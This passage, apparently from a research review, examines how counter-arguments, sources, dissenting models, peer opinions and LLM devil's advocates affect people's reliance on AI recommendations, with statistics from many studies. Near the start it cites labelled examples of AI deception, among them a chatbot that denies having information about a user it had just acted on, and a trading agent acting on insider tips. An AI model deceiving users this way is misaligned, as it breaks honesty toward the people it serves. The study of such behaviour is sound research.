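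Nobody had told the raters which answer Sonnet favoured. Some of these items may mislead people and models in the same way. But unassisted raters were right on 36.7% of Sonnet's errors across all the datasets, so shared confusion is unlikely to be the full explanation. The wording of the rationales probably revealed Sonnet's ranking.

In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a user asks a chatbot which statement about eating disorders fits their own demographic group, and the chatbot picks an answer that assumes the user is a man. When then asked directly about the user's gender, it replies that it has no such information. The correct label is "deceptive", and all three unassisted raters chose it. Sonnet's rationale for "not deceptive" stated flatly that the reply was truthful, while its rationale for the correct answer was hedged with "one could argue". Two of the three raters who saw the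 list chose "not deceptive".

In another example, a trading agent buys shares after repeated insider tips, then mentions the tips in its report to its manager. The correct label is "not deceptive". All three unassisted raters chose that label, while all three raters with the list chose "deceptive", but with less confidence than the unassisted raters. The list seems to have made them less sure but still inclined to agree with the model. The researchers picked examples with large effects, so these cases show what can go wrong but not how often.

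A list of candidate answers gives a reason for each one but doesn't have to identify faults in those reasons. For the mobility claim, a list might offer refusal, because the claimant walked 200 metres; payment, because she reports severe pain; and a new assessment, because the file contains little evidence. This list leaves out the treadmill, the handrails and the painkiller. A good counter-case identifies the fault in the reason for refusal, which someone reading the list would have to find alone.

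A model that ranks an answer second with 5% confidence tends to argue for it weakly, and readers pick up on the tone. Si and colleagues partly avoided this by prompting ChatGPT separately for each side. But arguing at full strength for an answer that deserves 5% confidence can make it look stronger than it is. Readers who go by tone will do well only if the model's confidence is a good guide, and in that case they add little to the model's own judgment.

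### Sources compared with a second argument

Sources have an advantage over a list of answers or a counter-case because the model did not write them. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested what sources add to an answer. They gave 308 people trivia questions with answers from an invented AI called Theta, and half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

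| What people saw with the answer | Agreed when right | Agreed when wrong | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The agreement rates come from Kim and colleagues, and the last two columns are calculated from them. Discrimination (d′) starts below zero because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the false answers sounded more plausible than the true ones. Explanations mainly lowered the acceptance threshold, making people more willing to agree with any answer, true or false. Sources raised d′ by about 0.5 and barely changed the threshold. The more discerning reviewer in the invented benefit figures shows the same pattern, but the two-sided rationales have not produced it.

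People achieved this while opening a link only 22% to 28% of the time. The links were real and relevant, and the linked pages were mostly accurate, even when the answer was wrong. In written comments, 45 participants said they had gone against Theta's answer when its sources contradicted it. A model can fairly easily write a good argument for a false answer, but accurate pages supporting one may be harder to find. Links would give less protection on subjects with many inaccurate pages, or if the model invented its sources.

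People look at evidence more often when it is easier to open. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, put two evidence documents one click away on the same screen as an AI's verdict on a claim. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim. Participants used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong; otherwise they chose to do more research. Every group had the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much the documents helped.

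The study shows that written explanations can draw readers' attention away from sources. Of the people who saw only a verdict and a certainty score, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% or 57% of those who also saw a written explanation, depending on its type. A counter-case also adds text to read, so it could have the same effect unless it directs the reader to the document.

So far, sources seem to help newcomers to a task more than opposed arguments do. But the opposed arguments were very long in Jain and colleagues' experiment, where sources did better, and Si and colleagues found that sources had no significant advantage over short arguments.

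Sources can mislead too, because the model chooses what to quote. It could accurately quote "Walked 200 metres without a stop" from the physiotherapist's note, and a reviewer who read only that line would refuse the claim. The handrails appear elsewhere in the same note. One sentence telling the reviewer to read the line about the handrails would also be a counter-case, and far shorter than a second full analysis. None of these experiments put such a short counter-case next to the sources.

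## Dissent from a second model or a second person

A model that overlooked the handrails when it recommended refusing the mobility benefit may well overlook them again when it writes the counter-case. How much a second model or a colleague would help depends on how often the second source makes the same mistakes as the first, and on what the reviewer does when the two disagree.

### A disagreeing model as the source of reasons

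Two models can be about equally accurate overall and still give different answers in a particular case. *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) proposes using the second model's explanation of its own answer, called a dissenting explanation, as an argument against the first model's answer. This avoids having to prompt a model to defend an answer it would reject.

They tested the idea on one-paragraph reviews of Chicago hotels. Half of the reviews in the dataset came from TripAdvisor, and crowdworkers who had seen only the hotel's name and website invented the rest. Participants had to tell which were real. The first model, a simple word-based classifier, was 87% accurate, and the second, a small neural network trained on the same reviews, was 79% accurate. Each model's explanation was a copy of the review with up to 15 words highlighted, not written prose. A standard tool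 called LIME chose the words that most influenced the prediction.

The two models disagreed on 32 of 320 test reviews. The researchers chose 20 of these, 12 that the first model got right and 8 that it got wrong. All 178 participants saw the first model's prediction for each review. One group saw nothing else, and a second also saw the words supporting the prediction. A third saw those words plus the second model's opposite prediction and the words supporting it. The fourth saw the words for and against the first model's prediction, both according to that model.

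People shown the dissenting explanation over-relied on the eight wrong predictions significantly less than people shown only the supporting words, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Reingold and colleagues reason that accuracy would have dropped if the dissent had merely caused under-reliance.

### Why accuracy had little room to drop

That reasoning doesn't work for these 20 reviews. People without any AI help, whom the researchers tested afterwards, scored 61%, and the first model scored 60%. Someone who copied every prediction would therefore have scored about the same as someone who ignored them all. With *H* and *F* again as the acceptance rates for right and wrong predictions, accuracy on this set is

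$$A = 0.6H + 0.4(1-F)$$

If *F* falls by 15 percentage points, *H* can fall by 10 without any change in accuracy. A reviewer who simply became more sceptical could produce the published result.

The study also had too little statistical power to rule out a modest loss of accuracy. The researchers chose the group size from a pilot, to detect the effects they had predicted, and they report no test of whether the accuracies were equivalent. With about 45 people per group judging 20 reviews each, the study had, by a rough calculation, an 80% chance of detecting a six-point loss and only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a three-point loss. More participants would have made smaller losses detectable, but accuracy still would not have been a good test of under-reliance. To test for that, the researchers needed to report separately how often participants accepted the 12 right predictions.

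They measured people's overall agreement with the model on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People who never saw the predictions scored 0.12, and people who saw a prediction with supporting words scored 0.34. Those who saw the dissenting explanation scored about the same as the unaided group. The dissent seems to have cancelled out the recommendation, much as the opposing analysis did for Jain and colleagues' raters.

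The choice of reviews may also have hidden a benefit of dissent. In ordinary use these two models would agree on nine reviews in ten, so a reviewer could use a dissent to identify cases that deserve a closer look. Participants in the experiment couldn't do this because they saw a dissent on every review.

An agency that wanted more dissent could train a second model to contradict the first, which Reingold and colleagues also tried. One method raised disagreement from about 9% of reviews to 17%, but the share of the first model's errors that the second corrected fell from 40% to 36%. Those figures imply that the dissenting model was right in about 55% of disagreements before this training and about 25% afterwards. The researchers could also retrain a model until it reversed its prediction on almost any chosen review. A model that dissented on every review would be wrong about 88% of the time,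 because that is how often the original predictions were right.

### A second opinion without reasons

A second opinion can also be an answer without reasons. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) ran three preregistered experiments in which people judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. For each review, participants saw an AI's answer, which was right 15 times out of 20. Some also saw another crowdworker's answer, without reasons.

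The researchers had collected these answers from 34 people who worked without the AI. They picked three people from that pool who agreed with the AI most often, three who agreed about half the time and three who agreed least. The last column below is calculated from the agreement rates the researchers report.

| Source of the second opinion | Disagreed when AI right | Disagreed when AI wrong | Source's own accuracy |
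|---|---|---|---|
| High-agreement peers | 18% | 40% | 72% |
| Medium-agreement peers | 49% | 53% | 52% |
| Low-agreement peers | 69% | 73% | 42% |

In the first experiment, 428 people saw either no second opinion or one beside every recommendation. Second opinions reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance at all three levels of agreement, without significantly changing accuracy. With high-agreement peers, over-reliance fell by 12.0 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6.1. With changes of that size, a second opinion improves accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 66% of the time. Two-sided rationales had similar break-even points in the experiments by Si and colleagues and by Palod and colleagues.

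A peer's disagreement reduced people's reliance on the AI by about the same amount whether the peer was right or wrong. In the researchers' regression, disagreement from a high-agreement peer lowered the log-odds of following the AI by 1.21 when the AI was right and by 1.14 when it was wrong. Participants weren't judging the objections on their merits, so objections could help them tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones only by appearing more often on the wrong ones. Objections from low-agreement peers appeared almost as often on right answers as on wrong ones.

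Participants may have had little else to base their decisions on. Each film review was at least 280 words long, and the median participant finished all 20 in about three minutes, which is too fast to have read them properly. The main statistical tests also treat a person's 20 decisions as if 20 different people had made them, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

In the second experiment, with 516 people, the researchers told some participants that the second opinion came from another AI. These were the same human opinions as before, and the label made no significant difference. Two of the four groups that saw a second opinion were significantly less accurate than participants who saw none. Real models would disagree on different cases, so this experiment tests only how people react to the label.

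Later studies that gave people several pieces of AI advice also changed how much people relied on it, without making them better at judging when it was right. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), disagreement within a panel of AIs could make people less willing to follow the majority, but it did not necessarily make their decisions more accurate. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment that split an AI's advice into a separate recommendation for each type of input, and these recommendations could conflict. People who saw the separate recommendations and explanations followed the AI more often and made the right decision 66.9% of the time, compared with 61.8% for people who saw only the overall advice. However, they were no better at telling right advice from wrong.

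### Asking for a second opinion

A second opinion does most harm when the AI is already right, so in their third experiment Lu and colleagues gave people a button to request a peer's answer. Among all 336 participants, those with the button still under-relied on the AI more than those without it, and the fall in over-reliance was not significant. More than 60% of those with the button never used it.

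The encouraging result comes from comparing 31 people who asked a high-agreement peer at least once with matched people of similar backgrounds who had no button for asking. Over-reliance was 47% among those who asked and 61% among their matches, with no significant increase in under-reliance. Together with the accuracy figures, this implies that d′ rose from about 0.5 to 0.9, which would be a real improvement in telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

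However, this was an exploratory comparison of people who had chosen to ask. Matching on age, education and similar traits can't remove every difference between them and people who might never have asked. The 44 people who asked low-agreement peers under-relied on the AI more than their matches did, as in the earlier experiments. People also weren't much better than chance at knowing when to ask. Those who ever asked a high-agreement peer did so on 51% of the AI's wrong answers and 47% of its right ones.

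### How often models make the same mistake

The second opinions in these experiments came from people. If an agency uses a second language model instead, that model will usually miss any error it shares with the first. It will agree with the refusal, and the reviewer may take that as confirmation. If the second model is instructed to object anyway, it will have to criticize something other than the real mistake, such as the claimant's driving.

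Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, the rate is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose each of two models accepts 10% of false claims. If their errors were independent, only 1% of false claims would get past both, so the second model would catch 90% of the first one's errors. If their errors had a correlation of 0.36, it would catch only 58%.

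That was the average correlation Gorbett and colleagues found between open-weight models from the same family, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. For models from different families it was 0.26, which would raise the catch rate in this example to 67%. In practice the benefit was smaller and less consistent. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs, and the mixed pairs did slightly worse with another type of classifier. Each model's accuracy mattered more than its family.

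Leading commercial models share many errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

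*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compared 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mix of standard tests, the models' errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.46 across families. On a harder test the figures were 0.40 and 0.38, so choosing another company's model made almost no difference. All 67 models in a larger pool, which included GPT-5.5, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems.

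Models from different companies can make more similar errors than models from the same company. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), the pair with the most similar errors was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.44 for two OpenAI models. At the average correlation of 0.39, the formula Kohli uses makes two models worth about 1.4 independent opinions and nine worth about 2.2. Panels of people were roughly twice as independent by the same measure. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The task was to judge how two sentences relate, and the correct answer was whatever the majority of 100 people chose, so some of the shared errors may reflect a consistent difference in how models and people read the labels.

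Even when models share many errors, one of them can still offer a correct dissent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Yet at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%, so some other model had the correct answer to about five in six of the questions the best model got wrong. But nobody would have known which model to believe, and a majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time.

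### The same model or a different one as critic

Models are often worse at criticising their own work than other models' work. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower when evaluating its own reasoning than when evaluating other models' reasoning, and two other models also did worse on their own reasoning. However, two of the models in *AudioProcessBench* (2026) were better at judging their own reasoning than that of other models.

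In *RealCritic* (2025), most models fixed fewer than 5% of their own wrong solutions, while critiques of other models' work fixed 30% to 45% of wrong solutions on basic tasks. Those critiques were also more likely to make correct solutions wrong, so models are not necessarily better at telling right solutions from wrong ones when they critique another model's work.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had models look for 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. One review by Claude in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come more from GPT-5.4 being a stronger critic than from its being a different model. Claude had also planted the errors, on instruction,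 so they were mistakes it could recognise. The experiment may therefore understate how badly a model overlooks errors it makes unknowingly.

Only about 30% of the points raised by either Claude or GPT-5.4 matched a planted error, although some of the others may have identified real flaws. In 136 cases, critics from other developers appear to have wrongly objected that a feature or tool in Claude's text did not exist, probably because they had not learned about it. A reviewer who was also unaware of it could easily have accepted the objection.

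Song did not test human reviewers, and no published experiment seems to have compared how written counter-cases from the same model and from a different one affect people. The closest is the hotel-review study, in which Reingold and colleagues found significantly lower over-reliance when the opposing words came from a second model than when they came from the first. But the participants who saw the second model's words also saw its opposite verdict, which alone may have made them doubt the first model.

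## A devil's advocate in group decisions about reoffending

The second opinions described so far went to people working alone. Many recommendations go to groups, such as juries, parole boards or tribunals, where a member with doubts may keep quiet once the others seem to agree. Chiang and colleagues had earlier found that groups over-relied on AI more than individuals did. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate* (2024), Chiang, Lu and colleagues therefore added a language model to some groups' discussions and told it to object.

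### Assigned and sincere dissent

The Catholic Church began appointing a devil's advocate against each candidate for sainthood in 1587, and management researchers later tried the practice on business decisions, where it often helped. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, groups with a devil's advocate considered more solutions to a case problem and chose a better one than groups that followed an expert-based approach. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) found in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* that middle managers made better decisions with a devil's advocate than by seeking consensus, but accepted those decisions less readily. Results vary, and in a business simulation described in *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), dialectical inquiry, which requires the critic to propose a rival plan, worked better than devil's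 advocacy or consensus.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that a role-played objection could have the same effect as a sincere one. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) gives Nemeth's account of a first experiment, in which people set compensation for an injury while exchanging typed messages with three others, whose messages were scripted. In some groups, one of the three argued for a much higher sum as a sincere opinion. In others, the same person made identical arguments after the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. People who faced the sincere dissenter later listed thoughts on both sides of the case, while those who faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts in favour of their own first position.

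Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group knew that one advocate privately disagreed with the script and that another agreed with it, but did not know what the third believed. Only the sincere dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions to a management problem; even the advocate known to believe the argument did not. Nemeth's explanation is that people engage less with someone playing a part because they have no chance of changing that person's mind.

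*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) describes an experiment with 201 employees and managers. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking only for information that supported their preferred option. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) report that a devil's advocate still reduced this bias somewhat.

Nemeth also allows for an exception in an interview with Schlitz, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. After agreeing to buy a stock, the staff of one investment firm spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong. Nemeth considers this close to sincere dissent, even though the firm requires it. But the memo seems to help mainly by changing how its writers think, and they would lose that benefit if a model wrote it for them.

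### What changes when the advocate is a model

People playing devil's advocate often struggle to argue points they don't believe, according to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026), and they may worry about how the group will treat them afterwards. A model has no social standing to lose, and Chiang and colleagues hoped one could present "genuine opposing viewpoints" without making any member of the group feel unsafe.

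That deals with the advocate's side of the problem. But in Nemeth's experiments the devil's advocate and the sincere dissenter typed the same words, so nerves or half-hearted arguments can't explain why one worked better. They differed only in whether the listeners knew that someone had asked for the objection. Chiang and colleagues' participants also knew, because the researchers told them that a devil's advocate powered by a language model would join the discussion and marked its messages with a red skull.

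A later experiment suggests that people may discount an objection because it comes from a model, even when a person first raised it. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 people in Korea into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors were told they would decide whether the junior got a bonus, and the two roles were given instructions that led them to prefer different options. In one condition, OpenAI's GPT-4o posted a counterargument to the majority view after every eight messages. In another, the junior could also privately send objections to GPT-4o, which reworded them and posted them as its own.

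The groups chose the seniors' preferred option about 80% of the time, and the counterarguments had little effect on decisions. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." GPT-4o's own counterarguments made juniors more satisfied with the process and the outcome. But juniors who could send objections through GPT-4o felt less safe speaking up, and more marginalised, than they did with no AI. They had expected their views to carry more weight coming from the AI, but saw the seniors disregard those views. The tasks had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether the seniors should have listened.

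### Four advocates and a biased risk model

In Chiang and colleagues' study, 350 participants worked in 120 groups that each started with three members. For each case, they read eight facts about a real defendant, including age, race and criminal record, and predicted on their own whether the defendant would reoffend within two years. They then saw a prediction from a risk model called RiskComp, discussed the case in a text chat and made their final predictions. The majority prediction became the group's decision, and each correct decision earned a bonus of 40 cents.

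The researchers had deliberately biased RiskComp by removing from its training data every Black defendant with fewer than ten prior adult offences, which left only Black defendants with long records. About nine in ten defendants fall below that cut-off. On the cases in the experiment, RiskComp was right 37.5% of the time for Black defendants below the cut-off and 62.5% of the time for everyone else. Each group of participants judged two Black defendants below the cut-off and six other defendants, so RiskComp was right on about 56% of cases overall. Participants had reason to expect better, because RiskComp had been right in six of their eight practice cases, which included no Black defendants below the cut-off.

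The advocate was GPT-3.5, which also wrote the arguments in Si and colleagues' fact-checking experiment. There were four versions of the advocate, and another 24 groups had none.

| What the advocate attacked | Three short criticisms at the start | Replies throughout |
|---|---|---|
| RiskComp's prediction | 28 groups, no significant change in accuracy | 28 groups, significantly more accurate |
| The group's first majority view | 23 groups, no significant change in accuracy | 17 groups, no significant change in accuracy |

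Because there were only two possible predictions, an advocate against the majority ended up defending RiskComp whenever the majority disagreed with it.

In the interactive versions, GPT-3.5 first classified each message as an analysis of the case, a question or something else, and went no further unless it was an analysis. It then judged whether the analysis sided with the devil's advocate's target, either RiskComp or the majority. If it did, GPT-3.5 read the whole discussion so far and wrote a sentence or two challenging the person's reasoning.

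The interactive advocate against RiskComp therefore argued only with people who accepted RiskComp's prediction, and did not challenge those who wrongly rejected it. The one-off version criticised the prediction every time, even if all three group members had already rejected it.

### Results for right and wrong predictions

Only the interactive advocate against RiskComp made groups significantly more accurate than groups with no advocate (β = 0.135, p = 0.047). Chiang and colleagues measured each decision against how other groups did on the same case, so the coefficient is in standard deviations. By a rough calculation, the gain is at most seven percentage points, or about one extra correct decision for every two groups.

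The source of the improvement is unclear. None of the four advocates significantly changed how often groups followed RiskComp when it was wrong. When it was right, the result closest to significance was that groups with the one-off advocate against it followed it slightly *more* often (β = 0.200, p = 0.062). This may be chance, but it would also fit Nemeth's finding that a devil's advocate can lead people to build up the case for what they already think.

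The paper reports these results only in standardised form, without the acceptance rates needed to calculate d′ and *c*. Greater scepticism alone could have produced the gain in accuracy, because RiskComp was right only 56% of the time, below the break-even points of about 60% to 66% in the Si, Palod and Lu experiments.

A good objection could have helped most with Black defendants with shorter records, whom RiskComp handled worst, but the interactive advocate's gain came mainly from the other cases (β = 0.122, p = 0.069). For Black defendants with shorter records, both interactive advocates appeared to reduce acceptance of wrong predictions, but not significantly. The one-off advocate against RiskComp appeared to increase acceptance of correct predictions (β = 0.619, p = 0.081). These estimates are very uncertain because each group judged only two such defendants. If two are drawn at random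 from the eight available, RiskComp is wrong about both more than a third of the time, which leaves no correct prediction to accept.

GPT-3.5 had RiskComp's prediction but no information about how the researchers had trained RiskComp. One group received the question "Is the RiskComp model biased against Black defendants?" from the advocate. RiskComp was biased against them, but the group could not have learned this from the defendant's profile. Groups could check some of the interactive advocates' remarks against the profile, such as a reminder that the defendant was 21 and not a juvenile.

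### A borderline result

The confidence interval for the gain in accuracy runs from 0.002 to 0.269, so the true effect could be close to zero. The researchers also compared each of four advocates with the groups that had none, and a standard correction for four comparisons would require a p-value below 0.0125.

The evidence that replying throughout works better than speaking once is weaker still. When Chiang and colleagues compared the four advocates, interactivity had no significant effect on accuracy, and its effect did not differ significantly between the two targets. Attacking RiskComp worked better than attacking the majority, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.064).

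The participants were also anonymous strangers with no expertise in the subject. The analysis covers only people who finished, and the researchers did not ask why others left. If an irritating advocate drove away the people least willing to argue, the remaining groups may have differed between conditions.

### The most accurate groups rated themselves lowest

Members of groups whose interactive advocate argued against RiskComp gave their own performance the lowest average rating, 4.1 out of 5, compared with 4.4 in groups with the one-off version. They also rated their teammates' information as less useful, at 3.8 compared with 4.4 in groups with no advocate, and less precise by a similar margin.

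Groups with an advocate had discussions about 200 words longer than groups without one. According to Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), dissent improves group decisions mainly by making discussion more intense. Longer discussions might therefore explain why groups with an advocate made better decisions and why their members thought less of their teammates.

If an agency had chosen among these advocates by asking people how well their group had done, it would have rejected the one with the best results. If it had asked about the advocate itself, it might have chosen that one, because people rated the interactive versions as better in quality and more collaborative. Satisfaction surveys help predict whether staff will tolerate a tool, but the agency would need cases with known outcomes to learn whether decisions had improved.

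Low ratings don't show that a tool is working, either. Some participants had good reason to be annoyed, because the advocate repeated itself or asked them to consider facts that were not in the profile. People who felt less successful may have had a more realistic view of the task, since RiskComp itself did little better than chance.

### Later experiments with groups

Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment with a newer model. The closest successor is *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), in which 138 groups of three tried to choose the best of three candidates for an academic job. Each member had some information that the others lacked, so a group could identify the best candidate only by sharing it. GPT-5 followed the chat and scored how helpful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or play devil's advocate. It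 stepped in only if one of these scored above 70 out of 100. It had no access to the candidates' ratings or to which candidate was best.

All three members chose the best candidate in 32.6% of groups without GPT-5 and 56.5% of groups with it. The figure was the same whether GPT-5 wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. Unlike the participants who argued with GPT-3.5, members of groups with GPT-5 rated their discussion no lower than members of groups without a model did.

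This effect is larger and better supported than the one in the reoffending experiment (p = 0.009 with both versions combined), but the devil's advocate may have contributed little to it. Most participants saw a devil's advocate message, but nearly all of them also saw a summary. The groups received no AI recommendation. A group counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and groups with GPT-5 were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the gain may have come from persuading one member to agree with two who had already chosen correctly.

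Helping groups share information does not always improve their decisions. Alsobay (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, gave a similar kind of task to 281 groups with 1,475 members in total. Groups with GPT-4o as a facilitator shared more information but did not make significantly better decisions. Groups with human facilitators did not make significantly better decisions either. The contrast with Córdova and colleagues' result could be due to the devil's advocate, but Córdova and colleagues also used a newer model and a different task.

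## Arguments against the reviewer's own choice

Some systems ask the reviewer for a decision, then argue against it. One of Chiang and colleagues' advocates argued against a group's majority view, and other researchers have tried this approach with people working alone. Like Lord and colleagues' experiments, this design challenges what people themselves believe.

A reviewer who decides first has to look at the file before the model's answer can sway them. But the argument that follows may just be the model's case for its own answer. Suppose the reviewer reads the mobility claim and decides to pay. A model that favours refusal then objects that the claimant walked 200 metres without stopping and drives herself to work. This objection repeats the one-sided rationale for refusal, presented as a challenge.

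### Objecting every time or only in disagreement

A system can object to every choice the reviewer makes, or only to choices that differ from its own answer. The worked example below assumes a reviewer who is right 80% of the time, two possible answers, and no link between the reviewer's mistakes and the AI's.

| When the system objects | AI accuracy | Objections aimed at a wrong choice | Wrong choices that draw an objection |
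|---|---|---|---|
| Every time | Any | 20% | 100% |
| Only when it disagrees | 90% | 69% | 90% |
| Only when it disagrees | 65% | 32% | 65% |

A system that objects to every choice a reviewer makes is usually objecting to a correct one, and the reviewer can't tell from the objection whether the AI really disagrees. But the system also challenges mistakes that the reviewer and the AI share.

Suppose the system objects only when it disagrees with the reviewer. Most of its objections will then be to wrong choices only if the AI is more accurate than the reviewer. Even then, each objection amounts to a recommendation. The system also raises no objection when it and the reviewer make the same mistake, which probably happens more often in practice than is assumed in the table.

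### Highlighted words for and against

*Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports an early comparison of these approaches. Its 140 participants each sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. They chose a category for each item before seeing any help and could change it after seeing the help.

Some people used an AI recommender, which gave its answer and highlighted words for and against it. Others used an analyst, which gave no answer but highlighted words for and against each category and marked the two most likely categories. The rest used a devil's advocate, which highlighted only words that counted against the person's choice, even when the AI agreed with that choice, and suggested one other category to consider. LIME, the tool from the hotel-review study, picked the words, so nobody in this experiment read a written argument.

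Some participants worked with a model that answered about 90% of the items correctly, and others with one that answered about 65% correctly. The researchers told participants how accurate their model was. People working alone answered about 80% correctly.

With the 90% model, people were significantly more accurate with the recommender than with the analyst or the devil's advocate. With the 65% model, accuracy was highest with the analyst, but only its lead over the devil's advocate was statistically significant. The recommender may have lost its advantage because, as in the worked example, a model that is less accurate than the person it advises is usually wrong when the two disagree.

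On items the weaker model got wrong, people made fewer mistakes with the analyst or the devil's advocate than with the recommender. On items the model got right, the devil's advocate led to more mistakes. Ma and colleagues call the first kind of mistake over-reliance and the second under-reliance, but they counted any wrong final answer, so someone who rejected the model's wrong answer and then picked the other wrong category still counted as over-reliant.

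The groups had just over 20 people each, and the 90% accurate model was wrong about only two items, so the results on its errors depend on those two. The experiment can't show whether choosing first helps, because every participant did. Participants were reluctant to keep using the devil's advocate, however accurate the model was.

### Evaluative AI

The idea behind the analyst comes from Miller's position paper *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). Miller imagines two friends with equally good judgement, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always gives an answer and defends it. Prudence asks what the person is thinking of doing and gives evidence for and against it, but never gives an answer. Miller argues that decision tools should work like Prudence and calls this approach evaluative AI. The tool may rule out unlikely options, but the person chooses which of the others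 to examine.

In Miller's medical example, the tool narrows seven possible diagnoses of a skin lesion to three. When a doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the screen lists the lesion's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for that diagnosis, and its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against it.

Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in support. Those who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who jumped to an early conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Miller admits that people might ignore evidence just as they often ignore explanations, and that the approach will probably take more effort. It suits important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to think about, so it may not suit an office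 that handles benefit claims all day.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on 302 people. Participants judged whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price, and the model was wrong about half of them. The researchers calculated how much each feature of a house counted for or against each price band, using a measure called the weight of evidence:

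$$\text{woe}(h \mid x) = \log\frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \text{not } h)}$$

Here *h* is a price band and *x* is a feature, such as the age of the house. The weight is positive if houses in that band are more likely than other houses to have the feature, and negative if they are less likely.

| What people saw | Agreed when model right | Agreed when model wrong | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and the evidence on it | 82.2% | 73.9% | 0.28 | −0.78 |
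| The same evidence, prediction hidden | 58.8% | 54.2% | 0.12 | −0.16 |
| Evidence on every price band, prediction hidden | 75.6% | 53.3% | 0.61 | −0.39 |

The agreement rates follow from Le and colleagues' figures for over-reliance and under-reliance, and the last two columns are calculated from those rates. Compared with showing the prediction, showing evidence on every band reduced agreement with wrong answers by about 21 percentage points and agreement with right answers by about 7. Discrimination rose by 0.33, with a margin of error of roughly ±0.25. People took about 18 minutes in every group. Neither Si and colleagues nor Palod and colleagues found as clear an improvement from a two-sided rationale.

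Hiding the prediction was enough to cause the full drop in agreement with wrong answers (middle row). But people in that group could not tell which price band the evidence was about, and many ignored it. Adding evidence about the other bands made the display usable again and restored most of the agreement with right answers.

The display may have worked because it showed how strong each piece of evidence was. When two bands had similar support, people could see that the model was uncertain. They would lose that signal if a language model argued for both bands as strongly as it could.

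Readers can still work out the model's prediction when it is hidden. If every band starts out equally likely, the model picks the one with the highest total weight, so a reader who adds up the evidence will reach the same answer. In a smaller follow-up experiment, the evidence on one house favoured a medium price and everyone chose medium, but the correct answer was high.

People were also still too confident when they were wrong. Le and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, on which 0 is perfect. People who saw evidence on every band averaged 0.27 and those who saw the prediction averaged 0.29, a significant difference. But someone who gave every answer a 50% chance of being right would have scored 0.25.

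### Comparing the AI's answer with the reviewer's

Miller objects to contrastive explanations, which give reasons for preferring the recommended option to a named alternative, because they support only the machine's answer. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested such explanations with the reviewer's likely answer as the alternative.

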